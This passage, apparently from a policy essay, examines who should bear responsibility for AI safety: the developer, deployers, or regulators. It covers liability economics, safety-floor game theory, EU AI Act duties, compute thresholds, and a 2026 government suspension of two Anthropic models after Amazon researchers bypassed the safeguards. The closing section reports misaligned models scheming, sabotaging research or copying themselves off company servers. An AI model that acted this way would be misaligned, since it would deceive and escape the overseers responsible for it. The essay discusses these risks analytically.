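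A model can cross a risk threshold in one field but not in another. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. But it also said that the model, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", so it could no longer argue that the model would be of little use to them.

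McDermid and colleagues discuss three other arguments that researchers have proposed for more capable models: that safeguards will prevent the harm, that the model could cause it but reliably won't, and that a trustworthy AI adviser has judged the model safe. They are most sceptical of the last, since the adviser may share the model's blind spots, particularly if both learned from the same data. The other two again leave too many settings to assess. Whether safeguards work depends on who has access and what they try, and a model that behaves well in 400 settings may behave badly in one that nobody examined.

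Part of OpenAI's approach with Astra was to reduce the number of settings it had to assess. Axios reported in September 2026 that the company would limit the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the version it released to the public refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. OpenAI can find out who these testers are, what systems they work on and what could go wrong there, as an engineer would before putting a robot in a care home. It can't do that for the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT, so for them it has to rely on the model's refusals.

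## Who knows enough to prevent harm, the developer or the deployer?

Most of the companies that build on OpenAI's models know little about how it made the models, and OpenAI knows little about those companies. The defenders' fourth premise is that the developer is better placed to prevent harm because it knows more than any deployer.

A developer usually knows more about its model than the companies that deploy it, a difference economists call information asymmetry. The developer knows what data it trained the model on, which tests the model failed and what earlier versions did. If it hosts the model, it can also see how customers use it. A company that uses the model through an API usually sees only what it sends and what comes back. When the model gives a wrong answer about a drug, the company can't tell whether the cause is the training data, a recent update or its own prompt.

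The developer's advantage is limited because a developer can have a model's records without understanding the model. OpenAI had every record of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o but still learned from users that the update had made the model flatter people.

### The cheapest way to prevent an accident

The economics of liability offers a test for who should act. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, often called the least-cost avoider. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the accidents it prevents.

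The answer can change from case to case. Suppose a developer's training data include an old dosing table for children's medicines in which some figures are ten times too high. The developer could find the table and retrain the model on correct figures for $200,000. Otherwise, 300 companies that build medical products on the model would each have to spend $20,000 to test its answers and add a check against a reliable source, for a total of $6 million, or 30 times as much. The developer is the least-cost avoider, meaning the party that can prevent the harm for the least money, and only the developer can look at the table.

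Suppose a hospital uses a developer's model to summarise patients' notes, and the notes contain the abbreviation "MS", which can stand for morphine sulphate, magnesium sulphate or multiple sclerosis. The hospital is the least-cost avoider, meaning the party that can most easily prevent the harm, because it can give the system a list of its own abbreviations in an afternoon. The developer would have to collect lists from every hospital, keep them up to date and know which hospital had sent each request.

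The dosing case is more complicated if the developer doesn't know the table exists. It may find out only when a pharmacist reports a strange answer. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff asked who is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. A developer that never hears about the wrong doses can't make that comparison, even if the repair would be cheap. The pharmacist's report may therefore be more useful than another round of tests.

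Some accidents also call for precautions from both the developer and the deployer. The hospital should keep its pharmacist even after the developer has corrected the data. If the law makes only one of them responsible, the other may take less care.

### How a rule for one firm changes the other

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) used game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, to study this problem in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares it to food safety. If the law made restaurants inspect every ingredient but required nothing of their suppliers, the suppliers might relax their own checks.

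The mathematical model has a developer and a downstream firm, which might adapt an AI model to summarise doctors' notes. In the simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero. The developer moves first and adds an amount a. The downstream firm then adds an amount b, so the finished product has a safety level of s = a + b. Each firm's cost is the square of what it adds, which means that every further improvement costs more than the last. Safer products earn more, and here the revenue simply equals s. If the firms split it evenly, their profits are:

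- developer: s/2 − a²
- downstream firm: s/2 − b²

Without rules, each firm receives half of the extra revenue from any safety it adds, so it keeps adding safety until the next unit would cost more than half a unit of revenue. Both firms stop at 0.25, which brings the product's safety to 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Suppose a regulator now requires the downstream firm to sell products with a safety level of at least 0.4. Safety falls to 0.4 from the 0.5 the firms reached without the rule, because the developer now earns more by adding nothing and leaving the downstream firm to supply the whole 0.4. The developer gets half the revenue, 0.2, at no cost, which is more than the 0.1875 it made before. The downstream firm still makes a small profit of 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04, so it stays in business.

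The developer could leave the work to others only because the legal minimum, or floor, guaranteed that someone else would do it. Without the floor, if the developer had added nothing, the downstream firm would have added only 0.25, leaving the developer with a profit of 0.125.

The same formulas give the results of other rules:

| Rule | Developer adds | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
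|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Floor of 0.4, downstream only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Floor of 1, downstream only | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.5, developer only | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Floor of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the final product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the developer and deployer split revenue evenly, a safety floor on the deployer has no effect below 0.375, makes the product less safe between 0.375 and 0.5, and makes it safer above 0.5, until it becomes so strict that the firms give up. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both firms get a share of the revenue, some weak floor makes the product less safe. The range of harmful floors widens as the developer's share grows. A rule on the developer alone doesn't have this effect, because the developer can't rely on the deployer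 to meet it.

A strict rule on the downstream firm alone can make the product as safe as rules on both firms, but the developer then contributes only enough to keep its partner from quitting. If the downstream firm's costs were slightly higher than expected, it would leave the market. When both firms have duties, each earns more than it would without any rules. Without rules, each does too little because it receives only half the benefit of its own work and can't trust the other to do more. Rules on both firms provide that assurance, so Laufer and colleagues call them a commitment device.

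### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that either firm can supply the missing safety. A developer and a deployer can both test for biased summaries, so one may well leave the testing to the other. But a deployer with only API access can't remove a dosing table from the training data. If it couldn't make the product acceptable another way, it would have to withdraw, and the developer would lose the revenue. Backfiring is therefore most likely when both firms could do the work.

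This effect also depends on customers rewarding safety. The developer in the example invests 0.25 without any rule because safer products earn more. If buyers can't tell a safe product from an unsafe one, the developer may already be investing nothing, so it would have nothing to cut under a weak rule. Critics who think competition has driven voluntary safety work close to zero therefore have less reason to worry about this effect than people who think the market works fairly well.

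The simple version also has just one downstream firm. Suppose instead that the developer supplies three firms, which serve hospitals, law firms and banks, and that its costs are three times as high, so every product again reaches a safety level of 0.5 without rules. Only the hospitals' supplier faces a safety floor. With a floor of 0.4, the developer changes nothing, because cutting its safety work would lose it too much revenue from the law firms and banks. With a floor of 0.49, it cuts its contribution from 0.25 to about 0.17. The hospital product slips to 0.49, and the products for law firms and banks fall to about 0.42, although no rule applies to them. Serving several markets makes a floor less likely to backfire, but a floor that does backfire can also reduce safety for customers outside the regulated sector.

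The firms in the model know everything they need to, but a real deployer often can't see how much safety work the developer has done, so it doesn't know how much to add. The downstream firm in the model also can't reduce safety, whereas real fine-tuning can weaken an AI model's protections, as Laufer and colleagues acknowledge. In the journal version, *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, they describe the results as theoretical and warn against reading them as observations about current AI policy. They show how a weak downstream rule could backfire, but give no evidence that any real one has.

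Even so, their argument exposes a weakness in looking for a single least-cost avoider. If a hospital is responsible for everything it can check more cheaply than the developer can, the developer may stop checking some of those things itself.

### What developers tell everyone else

Deployers can do their share only if someone tells them about the model they are using. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers from 0 to 100 on what they disclose about their models and how they make them. One co-author, Sayash Kapoor, also wrote with Narayanan that safety isn't a model property. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest, with 95. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, they shared no information about their training data, their models' risks or what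 they do to reduce those risks.

The drop in the average overstates how much developers have changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several criteria stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. Without those two, the average is about 45, still well below 58, though the stricter criteria may account for some of the remaining gap.

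Deployers may know more than a low score suggests, since the index covers what companies publish, and a large customer may learn more under a confidential contract. Some of the criteria, such as environmental impact, also have little to do with preventing accidents in a hospital. But a small company without bargaining power depends heavily on public information. The gap between IBM and xAI suggests that much of the secrecy is a choice, because IBM also has competitors and trade secrets.

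The EU's AI Act makes some disclosure compulsory. Under Article 53(1)(b), the developer of a general-purpose model must give companies that build it into their products enough information to understand what it can and can't do, and to meet their own legal duties. Annex XII lists the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of systems it can go into, and the developer's rules on acceptable use
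- its architecture and number of parameters, the inputs it accepts and the outputs it produces
- what a company needs, technically, to integrate it
- where applicable, the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected and prepared them.

This list is more useful for connecting a model to a product than for finding the model's faults. It doesn't mention test results or known failures. Annex XI requires developers of the most capable models to record their evaluation results in a separate file, but that file is for regulators. Article 53 requires developers to give product makers enough information to understand a model's limitations, and a product maker could argue that it can't do so without the test results. The developer could reply that the Act also protects its trade secrets.

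*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) describes a chain in which the developer's documents help the product maker write its own, which then guide the organisation that uses the product. A hospital that buys a note-taking system therefore depends on the system's maker to pass on what it learned from the model's developer. If the developer leaves out a weakness in reading children's doses, the product maker and the hospital may not know to check for it.

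The Act relaxes these documentation duties for many openly released models. Teichmann attributes this to developers losing control over what people do with a model once they publish it. That is a good reason not to make developers monitor later uses, but a weak reason to excuse them from describing the training data, which they still know better than anyone who downloads the weights.

### Giving deployers the model itself

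Deployers could rely less on the developer's account if they could examine the model directly. Engler (2022) proposed in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* that developers be required to give the model, along with documents on its data and training, to companies that use it for hiring, medicine, education, finance and other high-risk purposes. Those companies could then attack it with other AI systems, remove parts of it, and test it inside the finished product as often as they liked. In return, they would take full responsibility for what the model did in their product, and regulators would deal with only one company per product.

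Engler's reasoning resembles the sociotechnical critique. He added that designing a general model well can't settle whether an application should exist. He also objected that developers discourage thorough testing by charging API customers for the amount of data they process.

The cost of running a model is probably no longer the main obstacle to testing it. Suppose a hospital tests a model's summaries of 10,000 notes, each 3,000 tokens long. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, processing the notes costs $150. But if a clinician spends five minutes checking each summary, the test takes more than 830 hours of skilled work, which the hospital has to pay for whether or not it has the model's weights.

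Having the weights helps most when a deployer wants to change the model, inspect it or keep it unchanged after testing. Few hospitals have the staff to change or inspect a model, and running a large one takes expensive computing power, as Küspert and colleagues note. Hospitals that want to try can choose an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Transferring the weights also ends the safeguards the developer runs on its own servers, and every copy is another opportunity for theft. Engler conceded that his proposal would probably make deepfakes, harassment and disinformation "mildly worse", and thought that no intervention at the model could prevent them. He was writing about models such as GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion. Giving thousands of companies the weights of a model as capable of cyberattacks as Astra would be much riskier.

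Making the deployer fully responsible also recreates the arrangement under which Laufer and colleagues found that rules can backfire. A developer that hands over its model and all its duties may invest less in making the next one safe. Engler's documents would be more valuable if the developer remained responsible for their accuracy and for faults it could have found before the transfer.

### What the deployer knows

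The developer's ignorance of the setting is as serious as the deployer's ignorance of the model. A hospital knows whether its patients are mostly children, whether a doctor reads each summary before prescribing, and how long that doctor has to read it. If staff start signing off summaries without opening the original notes, a manager on the ward can notice, while the developer may see only that the hospital is sending more requests.

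In *Regulating ChatGPT and Other Large Generative AI Models*, Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) objected to draft EU rules that would have made developers manage the risks of every possible high-risk use of a model. They thought a developer could hardly comply, because a model has so many possible uses. They wanted the rules to focus on specific high-risk applications, and therefore on the deployers and professional users who choose them. Developers would keep some basic duties, including one to guard against discrimination, since biased training data can affect every product built on the model. Developers and deployers would also have to cooperate, under procedures that gave deployers the information they needed while protecting trade secrets.

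The final Act follows similar reasoning for deployers. Once its rules on high-risk systems apply, Article 26 will require organisations that use these systems to arrange human oversight, monitor how the system performs and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They will also have to follow the provider's instructions and suspend use if the system presents a risk. Teichmann connects these duties to control, because only someone present where the system is used can make sure that a person really reviews the output.

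Deployers don't always have the knowledge that this division of labour relies on. A small company that adds a chatbot to its website may have no idea who uses it or what they do with the answers. A hospital knows its own wards better than that, but a fault that affects one patient in 50,000 could go unnoticed there for years and show up only when the developer compares reports from many hospitals.

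The developer's greater knowledge of the model therefore supports duties to look for common faults, correct them and tell others about them. It doesn't make the developer the best judge of whether a particular use is safe, or show that changing the weights is always the best remedy. In the abbreviation case, the developer can help most by warning hospitals that the model guesses at unfamiliar abbreviations.

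People who disagree about much else in AI policy accept that developers should have duties of this kind. In April 2023, while the EU was debating how to treat general-purpose models, the AI Now Institute, a prominent critic of the technology industry, published *General Purpose AI Poses Serious Risks, Should Not Be Excluded From the EU's AI Act*, signed by more than 50 experts and organisations. The signatories argued that such models carry risks from their development that downstream companies can't effectively remove, and that developers shouldn't be able to escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. They wanted regulation throughout a product's life, including developers' choices about data and design before any customer sees the model.

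AI Now is mainly concerned with present harms and the power of large companies, while the Future of Life Institute campaigns on catastrophic risks. Yet both opposed exempting the developers of general-purpose models from the Act, for much the same reason: a company that builds on a model can't fix problems it has no way to see.

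## Are there few enough developers to regulate?

The AI Now Institute and the Future of Life Institute both wanted legal duties for the developers of general-purpose models. Such duties achieve little unless a regulator can find the developers and check what they do. The defenders' fifth premise is that a regulator can do both, because very few organisations have the money to train a leading model.

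*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a policy that relies on this premise: safety standards for the developers of the most capable models, a duty to register and report, and a regulator that could enforce the standards, perhaps by issuing licences. A leading model then cost tens of millions of dollars to create but very little to use, so far more people could misuse one than could build one. Rules for hospitals, banks and power stations wouldn't stop a criminal who works outside them, but rules for developers might keep him from getting a dangerous model. (Cullen O'Keefe, one of the paper's six main authors, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in 2024.)

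The policy was conditional on highly capable models continuing to require large resources. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that if millions of people could build them instead of a handful, governments might need to put more effort into regulating uses and protecting against dangerous ones. Narayanan and Kapoor already recommend something close to that. So the disagreement is partly about how few capable developers there are now and how long that will last.

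### Counting models by their training computation

A regulator has to know which models a rule covers, preferably before anyone builds them. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, but its developer normally plans how much computation training will take. This is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Anderljung and colleagues suggested, as an example, exempting every model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, an amount of computing they estimated would cost around $100 million.

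A threshold based on training computation is simple and objective, and developers can tell in advance whether a model will exceed it. Anyone who can spend $100 million on computing can also afford some safety tests, and a university laboratory knows that the rules don't apply to it. But computation is only a proxy for danger. Models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and some of their abilities may be dangerous.

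The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Biden administration chose 10²⁶ for its AI Diffusion Framework, a set of rules on exporting AI. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models would exceed each threshold, using a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development.

| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
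|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The numbers rise because the training computation of leading models has grown by a factor of four or five each year, while the thresholds stay fixed. If it grows 4.5 times a year, today's largest model will have used about a ninetieth of the training computation of the largest model three years from now. Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold that covers only models trained with at least a tenth of the computation used for the largest model so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028.

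These forecasts assume that developers will keep dividing their computing power between large and small models roughly as they did from 2017 to 2023. The database includes only notable models, so the counts are probably too low, particularly for smaller models. On the other hand, neither the EU nor the United States would regulate a model offered only in China.

A count of models also overstates the number of developers. If each developer had released five of the 165 models, a regulator would oversee 33 companies, or 61 at the top of the range. Financial regulators supervise far more banks than that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted only twelve companies with new or updated risk plans in 2025. Judging by numbers alone, it seems likely that there will be few enough developers to regulate for the next few years.

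### What a threshold can miss

The stronger doubt is whether the dangerous models will be the ones above the threshold. In her 2024 essay *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the thresholds then in use were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. In her view, the relation between computation and risk is very uncertain and changes quickly, and regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Hooker also co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, which has 24 authors and states that not all of them endorse everything in it.

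Anderljung and colleagues had conceded part of this, since better training methods get more ability out of the same computation each year. They suggested that the threshold could fall over time according to a formula, whereas the one Kumar and Manning examined rises with the largest model.

Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, also the size of the largest training run, and that better methods cut the requirement to a third each year. After three years, the ability takes about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the largest run grows 4.5 times a year, it reaches about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a threshold set at a tenth of that would be 9 × 10²⁶. A developer could then use more than 200 times the computation that the ability requires and still be exempt. A threshold that fell with the requirement would cover that developer, along with everyone else who could afford a training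 run that by then costs less than $4 million.

A regulator can therefore keep the number of developers small or keep covering the same dangerous ability, but it can't do both for long. Defenders of model-level regulation can reply that the threshold should rise, because the newest abilities are the ones nobody has prepared for. Anderljung and colleagues similarly note that a model may stop counting as a frontier model once society's defences improve. The reply is reasonable, but it works only if somebody improves those defences, and most of that work is downstream.

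### The order to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government tested how much it could achieve by acting on one developer. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected.

On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions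 down, citing a national security threat it didn't explain.

The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model*, reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

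The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a piece of software and fix its flaws. The company said the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any trick. It objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding, and argued that no leading developer could release a new model under that standard.

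David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave a different account, according to Nolan. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had issued the order reluctantly when he refused. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that officials also complained to reporters that Anthropic had released Fable 5 before the government had set up a body to review such models. That review was supposed to be voluntary. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported those concerns as another possible reason for the order, but couldn't establish which organisation had gained access or how the White House had learned of it.

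On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, including more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, almost three weeks after going offline.

By then Anthropic had tested other models on the findings in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) names three less capable models that could identify the same flaws, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but more than 100 security experts and technology executives also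 wrote to the government saying that other models could do such work. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked what any normal defender would ask.

The government also had some reason for concern. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards much further than Amazon did, the public could have gained those abilities.

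### A long reach and a blunt tool

Defenders can point to the effect of a single government letter to Anthropic. Less than five hours after receiving it, Anthropic had cut off its own customers' access to Fable 5, and people who used the model through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services had to wait for Anthropic to restore access. The government would have needed months to find and persuade every organisation using the model. It needed to contact only one company because Anthropic kept the weights on servers under its control. If Anthropic had published the weights, people who had already downloaded them would still have had their copies after the letter.

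Neither the order nor the repair changed the model's weights, as far as Anthropic's account shows. The company trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The case is therefore evidence that a government can control a few companies quickly, not that the weights are the best place for protections.

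The same reach meant that the order also hurt legitimate users. It was aimed at foreigners, but American customers lost access too, as did the cyberdefenders for whom Anthropic had made Mythos 5. According to a British member of parliament, hospitals and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. If Anthropic's tests were right, attackers lost very little, because they could find the same flaws with models that stayed online.

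Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls export controls a blunt tool for this purpose. Governments designed them for goods, software and technical information that cross a border, but Anthropic's weights stayed in the United States and only access to them crossed the border. Reddie considers it unsettled whether existing law covers such access. A law written for AI models might have let officials require the new classifier by a set date without shutting anything down.

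*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, treats the reversal as a sign that such a restriction is hard to sustain when similar abilities are available elsewhere. That may be part of the explanation, but the controls ended only after Anthropic had added the classifier and promised officials earlier access to future models, which together were much of what the government had asked for.

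### How long the lead lasts

Regulating a few leading developers works best while nobody else can match them. Anderljung and colleagues collected examples of how quickly others had caught up, though they warn that these may not be typical. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a language model that beat it. Other researchers took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. When Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in 2023, copies were on public websites within a week.

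Followers also spend less than leaders. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT by training Meta's LLaMA on answers from one of OpenAI's models, a shortcut known as distillation. That figure leaves out what Meta had already spent to train LLaMA, and imitating a chatbot's answers doesn't reproduce everything it can do. But much of what made the leading model useful had become available to people who could never have trained it.

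In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The Fable 5 shutdown lasted almost a sixth of that time. The security experts who protested against the shutdown also said that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. The Chinese companies Zhipu and Moonshot each announced a large new model that anyone could download within a day of the order, according to AI Central's *Investor and Informant*, a commentator's newsletter.

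The developers four months behind the leaders are also large companies, and there aren't many of them. Capable developers may therefore remain few for years, but a government also needs authority over them, and an American regulator can't order Moonshot to add a classifier.

Anderljung and colleagues discuss the related worry that developers might move to countries with looser rules. They suggest that a country regulate the models people there can use, wherever the developer is based, because a company that wants those customers will have to comply. This could work on Moonshot if it wanted to sell to European hospitals, but the rule wouldn't stop an attacker in Europe who downloaded the weights.

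A four-month delay may still be valuable if defenders use it to prepare. Suppose a new model can find flaws in hospital software, and its developer gives it to the hospitals' suppliers first. If the suppliers can repair the worst flaws within three months, an open-weight model with the same ability arrives too late to exploit them. Anthropic's early release of Mythos 5 to cyberdefenders follows this logic. The delay is less useful against biological attacks, because nobody can prepare a health service for a new pathogen in four months. The average lag may also be a poor guide to any particular danger, since open-weight models could be much closer to the leading models in some fields than in others.

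### The least protected model

Some closed models have better safeguards than others, and an attacker can choose between them. Suppose five models could help with the same attack, and they refuse 99, 99, 98, 97 and 60 out of 100 requests for such help. Someone who tries all five will soon settle on the last, where 40 requests in 100 succeed. Improving the first model until it refuses 999 requests in 1,000 would make no difference to this attacker, but if the fifth model became as good as the fourth, the attacker's best chance would fall from 40 in 100 to 3 in 100.

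FAR.AI, a non-profit that does research on AI safety, compared leading models in July 2026, and its results suggest that in practice the weakest leading model sets the level of protection. Anthropic's tests of the Amazon findings are a small example. Fable 5's new classifier blocks the technique that produced the exploit code, but eight other models could write the same code, so the classifier does little to keep the code from an attacker.

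The argument has limits. Honest users don't look for the least careful model, so each developer's improvements help its own customers whatever its rivals do. Many people who misuse models are probably impulsive or lazy and use whichever one they have open. The leading developer's safeguards also matter a great deal for any ability that no other model has yet. A model with weak safeguards is no threat if it can't do the task, so protection depends on the least protected model among those that can.

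This greatly reduces what one company can achieve alone against misuse by determined people, though. It may spend millions of dollars on its next improvement and prevent almost nothing, because attackers go elsewhere. The same improvement could prevent a lot if every leading developer had to make it. Defenders of acting at the model should therefore prefer laws that bind all the leading companies over voluntary promises by the most careful ones, and the small number of companies makes such laws more practical. But a law can't improve the weakest capable model if that model is already on people's own computers.

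### Regulating people who modify models

Even if a regulator could supervise every company that trains a leading model, it would still have to deal with everyone who modifies one afterwards. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) includes people who only add scaffolding among these downstream modifiers, who range from hobbyists to large corporations all over the world. Most of the benefits of foundation models depend on them, because the original developer lacks the time and knowledge to adapt its model to every profession.

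Some of them also make models more dangerous. One might deliberately train away a model's refusal to give advice on obtaining chemical weapons. Another might improve a model's chemistry for a drug company and accidentally make it better at designing poisons. Williams and colleagues weigh three ways for governments to respond.

| Option | What it could involve | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate the modifiers | Testing a changed model for new dangers; reporting incidents | There are very many of them, and the rules would weigh most on small firms |
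| Make the original developer reduce the risk | Stronger safeguards; limits on which changes customers can make | The developer can't foresee every change, and may forbid useful ones |
| Add no new regulation | Voluntary guidance; clearer rules on who pays for harm | It may do too little |

The first option gives up the advantage of dealing with a few companies. A regulator could apply it only to modifiers who are likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level, but would then have to find them among thousands of others. Modifiers may also be unable to do the tests properly, because they know too little about the original model.

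Making the original developer responsible keeps the number of regulated companies small. This works well for a hosted model, because customers fine-tune it on the developer's servers, where the developer can inspect their training data, test the result and refuse to run it. It works much less well for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot see or prevent changes after publication. The regulator would also have no direct power over someone who got past the developer's safeguards and modified the model.

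Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both groups. They expect that regulation of the original developers will have to include some duties to limit dangerous modifications. They also recommend that governments monitor modifiers and be ready to regulate those who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This order is sensible because each step covers more people than the last, and a government can stop when the remaining risk is low enough. But it also implies that there are few enough developers to regulate only as long as the original developers can control what others do with their models.

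### Does regulating a few companies entrench them?

Critics of this approach worry that it will make the companies it covers more powerful. If complying with the rules costs $5 million, that adds 5% to the costs of a company that spends $100 million on computing for a model, but doubles the costs of a rival that spends $5 million. The large company can then keep its position without making a better model. Its staff also know more about the technology than the regulator does, so they may shape the rules to suit their employer.

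Anderljung and colleagues list these dangers themselves. Their main answer is the exemption for smaller models, which would spare the rival in the example. They also want governments to act against abuses of market power and support wide access to low-risk systems. They argue that small firms which build products on other companies' models would benefit, because those models' developers would already have dealt with some of the risks.

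The exemption protects a developer only while it stays small, and it has to pay the full cost just as it grows large enough to compete with the leaders. A fixed threshold also covers smaller companies as computing gets cheaper, which is one reason Kumar and Manning warn governments to plan for the growing number of models. Still, training a leading model already costs hundreds of millions of dollars, even without safety tests. The tests add to that cost, but a government can reduce the increase by paying for some of them.

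The risk that the regulated companies will write the rules is harder to dismiss. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for rating how serious jailbreaks are. It has invited other developers to join, and a shared scale might well have prevented the June dispute. But a start-up would have to use definitions that its largest competitors had drafted.

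A government can abuse its power over a few companies too. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the June order. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the same administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or reflected an extreme view of national security. An official told Axios that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration before release. A person familiar with the matter called the result a "de-facto licensing regime".

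Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set by law, with clear and fair criteria. A company that could easily afford to comply might gain from such a law at the expense of smaller rivals. Without one, however, officials can still switch off a company's models, as they did in June, without having to tell anyone outside the government what the company would have needed to do to prevent it.

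## Is misalignment a hazard inside the model itself?

The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was about what people might do with the two models. The defenders' sixth premise concerns harm that a model causes while its developer is still training or testing it, which cutting off users does not prevent. A misaligned model, one whose aims or methods nobody intended, can do harm without a malicious user.

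The argument from misalignment avoids the critics' main objection, that an attacker can hide the harmful part of a task from the model. When a model disregards its instructions, nobody has hidden anything from it. If the tendency to do so is in the weights, every copy has it before reaching a deployer. Deployers might contain the tendency, but each would have to do so separately. Of all the premises, this one gives the strongest support to the claim that intervening at the model is necessary.

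### Harm before release

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves might steal the weights, employees might misuse the model in secret, or the model might sabotage research or copy itself to computers the company doesn't control. Developers and outside testers had concentrated on checks just before a public release, which suit a car or a toy because the buyer bears most of the risk. METR compared developing powerful AI to research on dangerous pathogens, which requires strict precautions long before anyone uses the results.

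Only the last of these dangers is misalignment. Companies can deal with theft through better security, and with rogue employees through supervision, without changing the model. So even if a lot of harm could happen before release, the model's own tendencies might not be the cause. METR's remedies were mixed too, as it wanted companies to test earlier, guard their model weights, monitor internal use and publish their policies.

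Three months later, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommended that companies test models for scheming before their own staff start using them. A scheming model hides its aims from the people overseeing it. By July 2026 Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, thought that public release was "no longer the important barrier for harm". He wrote that a capable misaligned model would already do harm during training or internal tests, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

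### Can training make a model misaligned?

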